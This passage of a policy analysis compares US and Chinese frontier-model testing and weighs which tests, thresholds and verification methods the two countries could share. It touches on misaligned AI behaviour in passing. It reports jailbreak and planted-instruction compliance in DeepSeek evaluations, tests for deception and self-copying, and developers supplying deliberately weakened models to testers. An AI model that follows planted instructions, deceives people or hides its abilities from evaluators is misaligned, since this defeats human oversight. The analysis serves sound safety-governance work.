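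Keeping the test secret makes some sense, because a published threshold could reveal what American hackers can and cannot do. But Chinese testers cannot compare their methods with a test they have never seen, so the two governments would probably have to base any common hacking test on CAISI's unclassified work or on public benchmarks.

The US government has more experience of secret testing for nuclear risks. Since April 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the American nuclear arsenal, has worked with the national laboratories to test whether Anthropic's models could help someone make a nuclear or radiological weapon. The tests take place in a Top Secret environment. The NNSA, the laboratories and Anthropic have also developed software that recognizes dangerous nuclear questions, and other developers are learning the method through the Frontier Model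 Forum, an industry body. Asia Society thinks these weapons might be an easier subject for early talks with China than hacking, since neither government wants them to spread.

In April the White House pushed out CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job because he had worked for Anthropic. The Commerce Department then chose Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, to replace him. In June the administration reportedly told the center to pause publishing its evaluations while agencies carried out the executive order.

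If so, the pause was short or had exceptions. The center's assessment of a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, came out on 17 July, and the Kimi K3 results followed six days later. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, says the center has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. The claim about publishing looks too broad, because NIST's list of the center's publications includes an item on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August. The list also has two documents that use the term "super intelligence", so they probably date from after Trump's September order. One covers how to prepare for incidents during training and evaluation. The other is a draft guide to measuring uplift, the extra ability a model gives its user, and is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

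All the recent evaluations of individual models on that list are of Chinese models. CAISI's findings about Moonshot's model are public, but its findings about an unreleased OpenAI model stay private unless someone chooses to publish them. Keeping them private protects the companies' secrets and probably makes the companies more willing to cooperate, but it also means that Chinese officials see CAISI mainly as a critic of Chinese products.

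The White House has meanwhile been seeking closer ties with CAISI. In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

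The administration still relies on the companies' consent. In September Trump announced a voluntary safety pact after meeting executives from SpaceX, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and Nvidia, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). Because it is voluntary, the pact gives the government no more power to block a release than CAISI's agreements do.

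### Testing in China

In China, a company generally has to file a generative AI service with the government before offering it to the public. Asia Society describes this filing system as the primary clearance mechanism for generative AI services. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, runs the system and requires developers of large language models to provide a security assessment. The CAC works with technical bodies such as CNCERT/CC, the national response centre for cyberattacks. The American government has no equivalent filing system.

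Most of China's assessment is about content. TC260-003, a technical document that the national cybersecurity standards committee (TC260) issued in 2024, lists 31 risks, from inciting subversion of the state to discrimination and leaking trade secrets. The developer prepares at least 2,000 test questions, and the model must give acceptable answers to at least 90 per cent of a sample of them. It must also refuse at least 95 per cent of questions from a forbidden list and no more than 5 per cent from a permitted list. The 5 per cent limit prevents a developer from passing with a model that refuses everything.

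China's national standards now cover much of this. Tech Jacks Solutions' *TC260 National AI Standards*, a commercial compliance guide, describes four that took effect in 2025. Only the one on labelling AI-generated content is formally mandatory, but a company that wants approval has good reason to follow the others too.

These tests would catch a chatbot that insulted the Communist Party or gave instructions for making a bomb, but they would not show whether a model with command-line access and a day to work could take over a bank's network. The filing rules are also a poor fit for open-weight models, because the rules apply to services for the public in mainland China, while open-weight models have users all over the world.

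China's official account of severe risks is in another document, the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 has published in a new version every September since 2024. Version 2.0 covered misuse in hacking and in nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, as well as loss of control. It also introduced principles for grading risks by where a system is used, how capable it is and how many people use it, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. Grading on these criteria takes broader judgement than scoring a hacking test, and two assessors could easily disagree. Alibaba, Huawei and many of the country's leading research institutions contributed to the framework, which is one reason Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought it might become a foundation for future policy.

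TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns in its preface that AI is making cyberattacks more automated and larger in scale. It also says there are signs that models are starting to improve themselves at an accelerating pace, and that people should watch whether this could escape human control. The document groups risks into those inherent in the technology, those arising from its use, and wider effects on society, and it includes an appendix on AI agents. It goes further on self-improvement than CAISI's mandate, which does not name loss of control.

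The framework is non-binding guidance. In 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a Chinese state television report, the legal scholar Wen Yuheng compares it to a ruler that regulators can use to measure a company. Non-binding guidance seems to suit CAC. After issuing its rules on generative AI, the regulator became cautious about new binding law and has kept its influence through TC260's annual updates, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*.

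In 央视新闻's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei of CAC's data and technology centre says that China urgently needs regular expert tests for poisoned training data and backdoors in open-source components, and of the strength of models' safeguards. Li Yangchun, of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, describes a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators make spot checks. Wang's remarks suggest that much of this system still has to be built.

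China has no single agency like CAISI. The closest equivalent is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of institutions that represents China in AI safety exchanges abroad. It debuted around the Paris AI summit of February 2025, backed by senior figures such as the computer scientist Andrew Yao. Its members include Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and a Tsinghua University institute. CnAISDA does not test models itself, though several members do. One of them, the Beijing academy, is on the US Entity List, a trade blacklist, which would complicate any work with American officials.

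Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, have done some of the most detailed Chinese work on severe risks. Their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework of July 2025 proposes "red lines", at which a developer should suspend a model's development or release, and lower "yellow lines", at which it should strengthen safeguards. Neither organisation can make developers follow the framework. In a companion report, the laboratory tested models for hacking, dangerous biological and chemical knowledge, manipulation, deception and the ability to copy themselves. No model crossed a red line in those mid-2025 tests, but models have become much better at hacking since then.

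A major state-affiliated think tank also found that most of the coding models it tested lacked adequate safeguards against misuse for hacking, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. The same think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon. The preface to version 3.0 has a more worried tone, so either official opinion is shifting or Chinese experts disagree, as American experts do.

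At least one Chinese company has delayed releasing a model's weights because of the model's hacking ability. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but withheld the weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated it. Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. The delay was short, but Chinese and American developers evidently share some ideas about when to be cautious with a model.

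### What each country has found in the other's models

CAISI has published a series of evaluations of Chinese models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat DeepSeek's best on almost all of them. The gap was largest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20 per cent more tasks.

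The evaluation also tested safeguards. When evaluators used a common jailbreak, a prompt that tricks a model into ignoring its safety rules, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as agents built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task.

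NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* followed in December 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) came out in May. It found the model about eight months behind the American frontier overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. The gap then looked smaller in NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). The hacking results were as follows:

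| Chinese model | Result published | Its hacking result | American comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | 50.5% on CVE-Bench; 40.0% on Cybench | GPT-5: 65.6% and 73.5%; Opus 4: 66.7% and 46.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Similar to Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6 had come out four months before GLM-5.2 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Full control of the target in 0 of 41 ExploitBench tasks | Most capable models: 20 of 41 on average |

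A four-month lag can still mean a large difference in hacking ability. GLM-5.2 was close to Opus 4.6, the best American model in February, but it was probably far behind Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April, before GLM-5.2 came out. Mythos Preview was far better than Opus 4.6 at turning software flaws into attacks.

CAISI's summaries sometimes leave out details found in its test results. CAISI called Kimi K2 Thinking only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in hacking. The two models scored the same on Cybench, but Kimi K2 Thinking scored almost 14 points higher on CVE-Bench. It also narrowly beat GPT-5 on one of the two mathematics tests.

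The obvious objection to these evaluations is that they are political, and a Chinese reader could reasonably see the whole DeepSeek report as advertising. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and said they showed that "American AI dominates". CAISI measured hacking, safeguards, cost, popularity and agreement with Communist Party talking points. The last three have little to do with whether a model could cause a disaster, though they may interest an American government department choosing software.

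There are technical objections too. For the Kimi K3 test, CAISI turned off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. This allows a fair comparison of skill, but a criminal cannot use the American models with their safeguards off. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, so it might be more useful to a criminal than a stronger model that refuses. The jailbreak scores have a similar limitation. They measure how well a model's safeguards resist clever prompts, but anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can get around its safeguards, as NIST acknowledges about GLM-5.2.

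Some of CAISI's benchmarks are private, which prevents developers from training their models on the answers but also prevents outsiders from repeating the tests. The Kimi K3 assessment is also preliminary, and its overall hacking score is based on ExploitBench alone. Even so, the finding that Chinese models trail in hacking is convincing, because it has held up across several models and benchmarks and British testers took part in the latest work. NIST's full report on GLM-5.2 also includes appendices on CAISI's setup and scoring, which give Chinese experts something specific to criticise.

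Chinese evaluations of American models come mostly from researchers rather than regulators. Shanghai AI Laboratory included American models in its 2025 tests. Since November 2025, Concordia AI has run a public monitoring platform that compares models from China, the United States and Europe. Both cover hacking, biological and chemical risks, so they overlap with CAISI's work more than the filing tests do.

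Chinese testers have a harder job than American ones. They usually have to test closed American models through public interfaces with safeguards on, so a low hacking score might mean that the model refused rather than that it lacked the skill. The leading American companies also do not offer their services in mainland China, and restricted-access models like Mythos Preview are even harder to reach. Chinese researchers have argued that a proper safety assessment requires access to the system, but Asia Society says Washington can easily see calls for such access as an attempt to obtain sensitive technology.

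### Which risks do both countries recognize?

The United States and China state many of the same concerns about AI. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 44 documents from governments and companies in both countries. It found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy, and strong overlap on the need to tell users about a system and its outputs.

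The comparison uses documents collected in April 2024, before Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI safety, so the American half is out of date. It is also based on what the documents mention, and a government can mention a risk without testing for it. The two countries differ more on tests and thresholds.

| Risk | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | CAISI tests; a secret NSA threshold for "covered frontier models" | The framework names it; Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI propose yellow and red lines |
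| Biological and chemical weapons | CAISI tests; no public government threshold | The framework names them; the same two organisations propose lines |
| Nuclear weapons | Secret tests by the NNSA and national laboratories | The framework names misuse; no known official test |
| Loss of control | Absent from the risks that CAISI's mandate names | A principle of the framework; Shanghai AI Laboratory tests for deception and self-copying |
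| Political and other content | CAISI measures Communist Party talking points in Chinese models; no threshold | At least 90% acceptable answers and 95% refusal of forbidden questions |
| What a government can do with the result | Ask for up to 30 days' early access, which the developer may refuse | Withhold approval for a public service, mainly on content grounds |

China's thresholds for content are the only exact government thresholds that both countries can read. They are of little use for a shared test because American officials would never adopt a standard that includes loyalty to the Chinese state. For hacking, one government has classified its threshold and the other does not seem to have set one. Testers could still agree on how to run a hacking test and let each government set its own threshold.

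### Do the experts have any power?

Asia Society argues that both governments have what it calls an expertise-authority gap, meaning that the people who know how to test frontier models are not the officials who can decide what happens to them. In Washington, CAISI has the testers but cannot delay a release. In Beijing, power over AI is spread across regulators, ministries and security services, while much of the testing skill is in research institutes. Under these conditions, a dialogue endorsed by the two presidents is "a channel, not a process", because nobody below them can both recognize a dangerous test result and act on it.

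The briefing attributes the end of the Geneva talks mainly to this gap, since diplomats and generalists ran them. That is hard to establish, because chip restrictions and an American election also stood in the way of a second round, and the United States already had a testing institute in 2024. Some agreements also don't need experts. Meng Jianzhu could negotiate the 2015 promise on hacking without evaluating any software. The argument is stronger for common tests, where someone has to judge whether the other side's method is sound.

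The briefing also somewhat understates the US government's power to restrict models. It reports that the Commerce Department used export-control rules to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5, for fear that adversaries would jailbreak it. The government can therefore restrict a finished model without a licensing law. But that power belongs to the department's export-control officials, who have a different job from its model testers.

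Since the summer, the United States has brought expertise and authority closer together, at least on hacking. The NSA knows a great deal about breaking into computers, and under the June order its director decides which models are covered. If CAISI's senior staff move to the White House, they will also be closer to decision-makers. Trump has also set up a "Super Intelligence Force" there, though critics say it "isn't the answer", according to TechRadar's *'Yes, we will make that change'*. Participation in testing remains voluntary.

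These changes could make talks with China harder. The NSA spies on Chinese networks, so Beijing is unlikely to discuss hacking tests openly with it, and Asia Society doubts that the NSA should join the early rounds. Chinese officials already have reason to think that politics influences CAISI's reports, and they would trust its results even less if its testers moved into the White House and answered to the president's staff. A technical office at some distance from the NSA and the White House would be a more credible partner, but that part of the American system has lost its leaders.

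Unlike CAISI, China's CAC already has the power to make tests compulsory. It could add a hacking test to the filing process and require it for public chatbots, probably faster than Congress could pass a similar law. Version 3.0 of the framework and Li's plan for outside verification suggest a move toward such a requirement. To run the test well, CAC would need people with the skills of Shanghai AI Laboratory's researchers. It would also need a rule for open-weight releases, since a developer could publish a model's weights without launching a chatbot.

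For now, CAISI's natural counterparts in China are researchers without official authority. The Chinese regulator with the most authority has expertise mainly in content. American officials have little experience with either. According to Asia Society, they have not engaged seriously with China's AI safety researchers, even at international meetings that both attended.

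## What could they share about testing safely?

Much of the useful information about testing is less sensitive than the best American and Chinese hacking tests, and some of it is already public. Testers from the two countries could not safely swap those tests, even if their governments let them meet. A test that measures whether a model can break into a network can also help train a model to do it, and a rival could learn from the results how capable the model is.

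### How a test becomes training material

A rival who receives a well-built test doesn't have to build a training exercise. For example, a developer with the fictional insurer's practice network could let a model attack it thousands of times and, after each round, adjust the model's parameters to make the successful moves more likely. The developer could use the test's scoring program, which measures how far the model got, to decide which attempts to reward.

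RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from an American research organisation, cites hacking tests as an example of safety technology that developers could repurpose. Other safety work raises similar problems. Developers often train models to give answers that people rate highly, and this method works whether the raters reward liberal values or Communist Party ideology. Research into how models work internally has occasionally inspired more efficient designs, which would be especially useful to Chinese developers who are short of advanced chips.

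Test results are sensitive too. If Beijing reported that its best model always got stuck when moving from an office computer to a server, American officials would learn how far behind China was and which attacks to worry about less. If Washington reported that an unreleased model had completed every step, Chinese developers would learn that this was possible and worth pursuing.

Sharing another test of ordinary difficulty would probably not help China much, because Z.ai already runs the public ExploitBench on its own models and developers can ask models to write new exercises. A harder, unpublished test would help China more. Chinese researchers are likely to discover most of the same techniques eventually, but RAND argues that a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if AI progress speeds up. Recent gains in hacking ability support this, since Mythos Preview came only about two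 months after Opus 4.6 and was far more capable.

RAND also worries that safety measures, like "seatbelts and brakes", would let Chinese organisations move faster. It cites the precedent of the permissive action link, a device that prevents unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. The United States shared the technology with the Soviet Union but not with Pakistan, partly because American officials feared that Pakistan would keep its weapons at higher readiness if it had better control over them. This worry is weaker for tests, because a test can also show that a model isn't ready. Still, a Chinese commander might deploy a model sooner because it had passed a respected American test.

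RAND therefore prefers less technical subjects, such as risk management frameworks, definitions of dangerous capability, incident reporting, and the practical lessons of running a testing institute. It thinks the United States could learn from China about incident reporting. In January 2025, all three of China's AI regulations required some form of it, while American officials were still debating how to do it.

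### Which research is safest to share?

RAND's division between technical and nontechnical subjects is rather coarse, because some technical work is harmless. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) sorts the technical work by four risks.

Cooperation could make AI more dangerous everywhere, because a safety technique may also make models more capable. It could also help the rival more than it helps the country that is ahead. It could expose secrets from outside AI. For example, researchers estimating what an AI attack could do to the power grid would need to know where the grid is weak. Finally, a partner could misuse its access, perhaps by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

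Bucknall and colleagues rate four areas of research against these risks:

| Area | Makes AI more capable everywhere | Helps the rival more | Exposes other secrets | Allows deliberate harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols and good practices | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification mechanisms | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
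| Shared infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Protocols are the safest to share because the experts who write them mostly record common knowledge and can leave out anything secret. Verification is also relatively safe because the checker only tests a claim that somebody has already made. For example, a verifier would check whether the developer used a particular dataset, while an evaluator might try to discover what data the model learned from. Two countries are also more likely to trust a verification tool they build together. One of them could still build in a hidden way to fake compliance, so Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

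These ratings are the researchers' own judgements. They cover only the risks, so cooperation in an area that scores well could still achieve nothing. They also predate models as good at hacking as Mythos Preview. The gap between verification and evaluation is small compared with the differences within evaluation, which includes both quizzes that check whether a model repeats false claims and simulated attacks on a power company. The subject of a test therefore seems to matter more than its category.

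Countries can also compete over protocols. Bucknall and colleagues point out that states use international standards to promote their own interests, and that China has held foreign companies to telecommunications standards that favour Chinese firms. They consider such misuse the exception. Beijing could make a similar complaint about CAISI, which has orders to promote American dominance of standards.

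### Options for sharing

The same reasoning applies to what the two governments might actually exchange. In the table, the options start with words and end with access to closed models:

| Option | What a government would reveal | How it could cheat | Could the other side tell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common vocabulary and risk categories | How it classifies risks | Use the terms differently at home | Usually, from its public documents |
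| Reporting template | Its test settings, but not the tasks | Leave out or misstate settings | Partly, by repeating tests on open-weight models |
| Methods for elicitation and uncertainty | Possibly, how to get more out of a model | Keep its best techniques back | Rarely |
| Agreed thresholds | How much ability worries it | Report scores just below the line | Only for models it can test itself |
| Agreed test on its own models, with a published summary | Roughly how capable its models are | Test a weaker version, or make little effort | Sometimes, if outsiders get higher scores |
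| Joint test of an open-weight model | Its testers' tools and skill | Hold back effort | Often, by comparing results |
| Test by a third country | Access to a model, which the third country would have | Supply a specially prepared version | Partly, by testing the public version unannounced |
| Secure test of a closed model | Ideally, only the agreed score | Substitute a model or tamper with the hardware | Uncertain, because the technology is immature |

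The risk does not rise steadily from one option to the next. For example, a joint test of a model anyone can download may reveal less than a published summary of an unreleased model's hacking ability.

### Words and forms

The two countries have done the most work on vocabulary. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) and the Brookings Institution have held 14 rounds of talks on AI and security since October 2019. These are track-two talks, in which participants do not negotiate for their governments. Each side has published three reports on terminology. Their joint glossary, published in August 2024 and updated in January 2026, gives American and Chinese definitions side by side so readers can see where they differ.

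The two governments need shared definitions of AI risks because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. An American who proposes talks on AI safety may be thinking of a model that escapes from a laboratory, while a Chinese official could reasonably take the proposal to also cover hacking, data leaks and forbidden political content. If they agreed on categories of risk, each government could at least send the right experts to the talks. A government could accept a definition and then ignore it, but its own regulations would soon show this.

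To make their test results comparable, testers would need a common reporting form as well as a glossary. The form would list the model version, the tools the model could use, the number of attempts, the token limit, whether safeguards were on, and how the testers scored partial success. A Chinese reader could then see that one laboratory had averaged its runs while another had counted the best of three. The form could describe a hacking test without including the test itself.

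Testers could still fill in the form dishonestly. If they reported allowing a hundred attempts but stopped after ten, nobody outside the laboratory would know. But if the model is open-weight, others could repeat the test using the settings on the form and see whether they got a similar result. A government that expects such checks has more reason to be truthful about those models.

### Methods and thresholds

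Statistical methods for handling uncertainty are safe to share because they are ordinary mathematics and mostly in textbooks. Techniques for elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability, are more sensitive. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which greatly improved results on many tasks. Testers found this useful for measuring ability, and developers later built it into some of their products. A new technique that doubled a model's success at hacking would be as useful to attackers as to testers.

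The two governments could instead agree on a minimum testing effort. Testers might promise to give a model a standard set of tools, a certain number of tokens and at least fifty attempts, and to say whether they had used stronger methods. Each side could then keep its best techniques secret and still know that the other's low scores were not simply due to a lack of effort. Some doubt about a model's full ability would remain, as it does after any test.

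Agreed thresholds would give both governments the same criteria for when to be concerned about a model. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between leading Western and Chinese scientists, produced a list of five "red lines" in Beijing in March 2024. One was that no AI system should be able to autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses. The list did not include a test, so readers could reasonably disagree about whether Kimi K3, which succeeded in one of ten attempts to attack a simulated company, had crossed that line.

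Companies have also made promises about thresholds. In 2024, Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, joined Western developers in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments made in Seoul, promising to publish safety frameworks and set limits on acceptable risk. Seventeen Chinese companies signed voluntary safety commitments released by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state think tank. According to a CISS commentary, Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, and Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, have also begun to speak publicly about artificial general intelligence and safety evaluation. These commitments and statements give American and Chinese engineers something to compare, but under the Seoul commitments each developer chooses its own limits, and a competitor can choose looser ones.

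How soon governments should discuss thresholds depends on what would happen when a model reached one. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, calls for a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, and says it could work without trust. The warning signs seem feasible, but the brakes are harder because a country that stops developing a model will want to know that its rival has stopped too. Wagman accepts that each country would need to know this, but neither government can currently verify it for closed models.

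Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* proposes a slower approach, in which technical experts from government agencies would meet often to share information and research on assessing models, without bargaining over concessions. They would discuss red lines and limits on releases only after building some trust. MacCarthy, in *How the US and China can step back from the battle*, would likewise begin by sharing information about risks and methods, and expect no agreement at first. That order seems right for limits on releases. But the governments could agree much earlier on a threshold that only prompts a conversation, since neither would have to stop anything.

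### Testing their own models

In a more ambitious arrangement, American and Chinese testers would each run the same agreed test on their own country's models and publish a summary. Bucknall and colleagues would call this coordination, because the parties pursue a common goal separately. Neither country would have to give the other access to its models. Governments and companies elsewhere would get comparable information about both countries' models, which they now piece together from benchmarks run in different ways.

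Testers could summarize their results by reporting whether a model scored below, within or above an agreed range, and how many attempts they made, without giving exact scores. This would hide the details of where the model failed. It would also make borderline results hard to judge, because a model near the edge of a range might land on either side by chance.

A government that wanted to hide a model's strength could test an older version, make little effort to elicit the model's abilities, or publish nothing. Outsiders would have some chance of catching it. If Chinese testers reported that a Chinese open-weight model completed 12 steps of an attack, and American testers got it to complete 20, the Americans could show how they did it. Chinese testers would find this harder with a closed American model, but any success would still establish a minimum for the model's ability. A government that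 exaggerated its model's strength would be harder to catch, because outsiders who failed to reproduce the result might not have tried hard enough.

The developer could also publish a fingerprint of the model, a short code calculated from the model's file. Changing the parameters would almost certainly change the code, so an inspector could later confirm that a file was the one tested without the developer having to publish the file.

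Researchers are working on a stronger version, which Bucknall and colleagues call a verifiable audit. The developer runs the test and produces a mathematical proof that a model with a particular fingerprint gave the test answers. Anyone can check the proof, which does not reveal the model's parameters. Producing such proofs for large models has taken far more computing than running the models. A proof also can't show that the testers tried hard, or that the company has no stronger model elsewhere.

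### Testing the same model

Joint tests of open-weight models would avoid most of these problems, because both teams could download the same file and compare digital fingerprints before starting. The model is already public, so neither side has to grant the other access. Each team would still reveal how skilled it is at testing.

Suppose each team runs a test 50 times, and the Americans succeed 20 times and the Chinese 10. If their set-ups were equally good, a gap that large would appear by chance less than one time in twenty, so the teams would have good reason to look for a difference in their tools or scoring. With ten attempts each, four successes against two would mean little, since a gap of at least two would appear by chance almost half the time.

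If the teams got similar results on a public model, each would have more reason to believe the other's results on private ones. This seems to be the most useful thing a joint test could achieve. It would show that the teams are competent but not that they are acting in good faith, because a dishonest team could still test the public model carefully and its own models carelessly.

American and allied testers have tried this kind of cooperation without China. In 2024 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes ran a pilot test on Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. The test covered general knowledge, made-up answers and performance in different languages, but not hacking. China was not a founding member of the network and took no part in the pilot. The American and British institutes have worked together more closely. They jointly tested an OpenAI model before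 its release in 2024, and Kimi K3 in July 2026.

China could copy the network's method without joining it. The pilot used two freely available software platforms for running tests, Inspect from the British institute and Moonshot from Singapore. Shanghai AI Laboratory could run the same test on the same model and publish its results, and CAISI could respond, without either government signing an agreement.

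The choice of model would be more delicate. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so a programme restricted to them would look to Beijing like another American inspection of Chinese products. Testing one open-weight model from each country would be fairer. The teams should probably also begin with a subject less sensitive than hacking. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that false or biased content is one such subject, and see a particular need for cooperation on tests in several languages. If the teams later published a detailed comparison of the models' hacking ability, it might help criminals choose which one to download.

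### Could outsiders test closed models?

A third country could test models that the United States and China don't want to show each other. Singapore is the most plausible candidate. It develops testing software, and in April 2025 it hosted a conference that led to the Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities on AI safety. The 88 signatories came from 11 countries and included Chinese researchers. Britain has more experience testing models' hacking abilities, but it is an American ally.

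Sending a valuable model to Singapore for testing would be harder than agreeing to a conference there. The testers would learn a lot about the model, and hackers from other countries would have a strong reason to target them. A developer could also send a version trained to do badly at hacking. The testers could guard against this by buying access to the commercial version under another name and comparing the two. This would not work for unreleased models, which governments most want to know about, because there would be no commercial version to compare.

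Secure testing might remove the need for a neutral country. The model's owner would encrypt the parameters, and the testers would encrypt their questions. A protected part of a processor would decrypt both, run the test and release only the result the parties had agreed to share. Neither party would see the other's material. The processor would also issue a signed statement identifying the software it had run. The idea resembles the information barriers designed for counting nuclear warheads. According to Bucknall and colleagues, early demonstrations suggest a secure environment can keep test questions private.

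A question-and-answer test is much simpler than an attack on a simulated company, where the model needs tools, a network of machines and many hours. The more software the protected environment contains, the more places there are to hide a backdoor. The hardware would also be a problem. If the processor came from an American company, Chinese officials would have to trust that American intelligence agencies could not see inside it. American officials would have a similar worry about a Huawei chip.

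The owner could also load a weaker model for the test than the one it uses. A fingerprint would reveal this only if the testers could also check the model in use, which would mean inspecting the company's servers. Secure testing is worth researching together now, perhaps on small models with no secrets to protect. But it is unlikely to be ready for the best closed models in time for the next few meetings of the dialogue.

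### Research is ahead of government

Nearly all US-Chinese cooperation on testing has been research or unofficial talks. American and Chinese scientists write more AI papers together than researchers from any other pair of countries, according to Bucknall and colleagues. Since 2017, Americans working on AI safety have had more co-authors from China than from any other foreign country, though most American papers on the subject have no foreign authors.

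China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a runner-up in an annual essay contest, argues that research cooperation grew while official cooperation on policy collapsed, because private foundations could fund research and universities could host it without government approval. The Brookings–Tsinghua talks continued through a pandemic, a trade war and two changes of American president. By contrast, the two countries' cooperation on climate change relied on their leaders' support and shrank when Trump withdrew his in his first term.

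Scientists have also continued to meet through the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which held five sessions in Britain, Italy and China between October 2023 and early 2026. Participants at the Venice session chose verification as a subject for joint work, and a July 2025 session in Shanghai dealt with models that deceive people. In March 2026, researchers from the Safe AI Forum, the American group that convenes the dialogues, met Chinese scholars at Fudan University to compare how the two countries regulate frontier models.

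Some of the Americans involved have worked in government. Kelly worked on cyber policy at the National Security Council, and Beall was the first director of AI strategy at the Pentagon's AI centre. In *Ahead of Beijing*, they and Elmgren describe their efforts to find common ground with China on loss of control, which they planned to continue at a Shanghai conference in July 2026. People with this experience can explain to officials what the scientists have agreed, though they cannot commit the government to any of it.

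Little of this work has reached the officials who write tests. China Focus notes that there is no procedure for getting the Brookings–Tsinghua definitions into NIST's standards. It suggests appointing people to link the unofficial talks with NIST and China's TC260. This would take few resources, and each body could ignore whatever it disliked. Chinese researchers are often closer to the state, which gives them more influence at home but makes Americans wonder whether their opinions are independent.

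Governments have occasionally been more closely involved in the research. The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, from May 2024, involved 30 countries, including the United States and China. But the report reviews existing science and doesn't commit anyone to run tests, and scientists who sign a statement in Singapore cannot make Chinese or American laboratories follow it.

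RAND argues that early contact can make later cooperation easier. American and Soviet experts already knew each other when the United States shared its nuclear locks, whereas a lack of earlier contact hindered similar cooperation with China and Pakistan. Society Speaks' *Contingency Frameworks for Future U.S.-China Cooperation on AI Assurance and Security* (2026) summarises a proposal with a similar premise, that keeping open the option of working with China later serves American interests. On this view, American testers could draft a reporting form or choose a model for a joint test before anyone decided to hold one.

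### What the law allows

American law could stop an exchange even if both groups of testers wanted it. The clearest example is the Commerce Department's order barring foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5. Read literally, it would exclude a laboratory in Beijing, a British government tester and a Chinese engineer living in California. It is unclear whether the order is still in force or extends to Anthropic's later models. Either way, a joint programme that relied on a commercial American model could end at short notice.

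Asia Society suggests that the order may have encouraged governments and companies abroad to consider Chinese open-weight models, which Washington cannot switch off. If so, an order meant to keep a capable model away from attackers also made American models look less dependable to legitimate users abroad.

Other rules depend on who is taking part and what they share. American researchers usually have to check foreign partners against sanctions lists, and the material they plan to share against the list of controlled exports, which includes some encryption software. An American laboratory would need legal advice before sending controlled software to the blacklisted Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, even for a safety test.

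Chinese rules from 2021 complicate joint hacking tests because they bar people in China from giving unpublished details of a software flaw to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. If a model found a new flaw in Linux during a joint test, the Chinese testers might be unable to tell their American colleagues about it. The teams could reduce this risk by using invented networks or flaws that are already public, as ExploitBench does.

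American export rules generally do not cover information that is already published, so posting a CAISI test for everyone is legally safer than sending the same test privately to Shanghai. But criminals can also read a published test, and developers can train their models on it. These risks are close to zero for a reporting form or a statistical method, and American officials could publish either one without waiting for the next round of talks.

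## How would an AI incident channel work?

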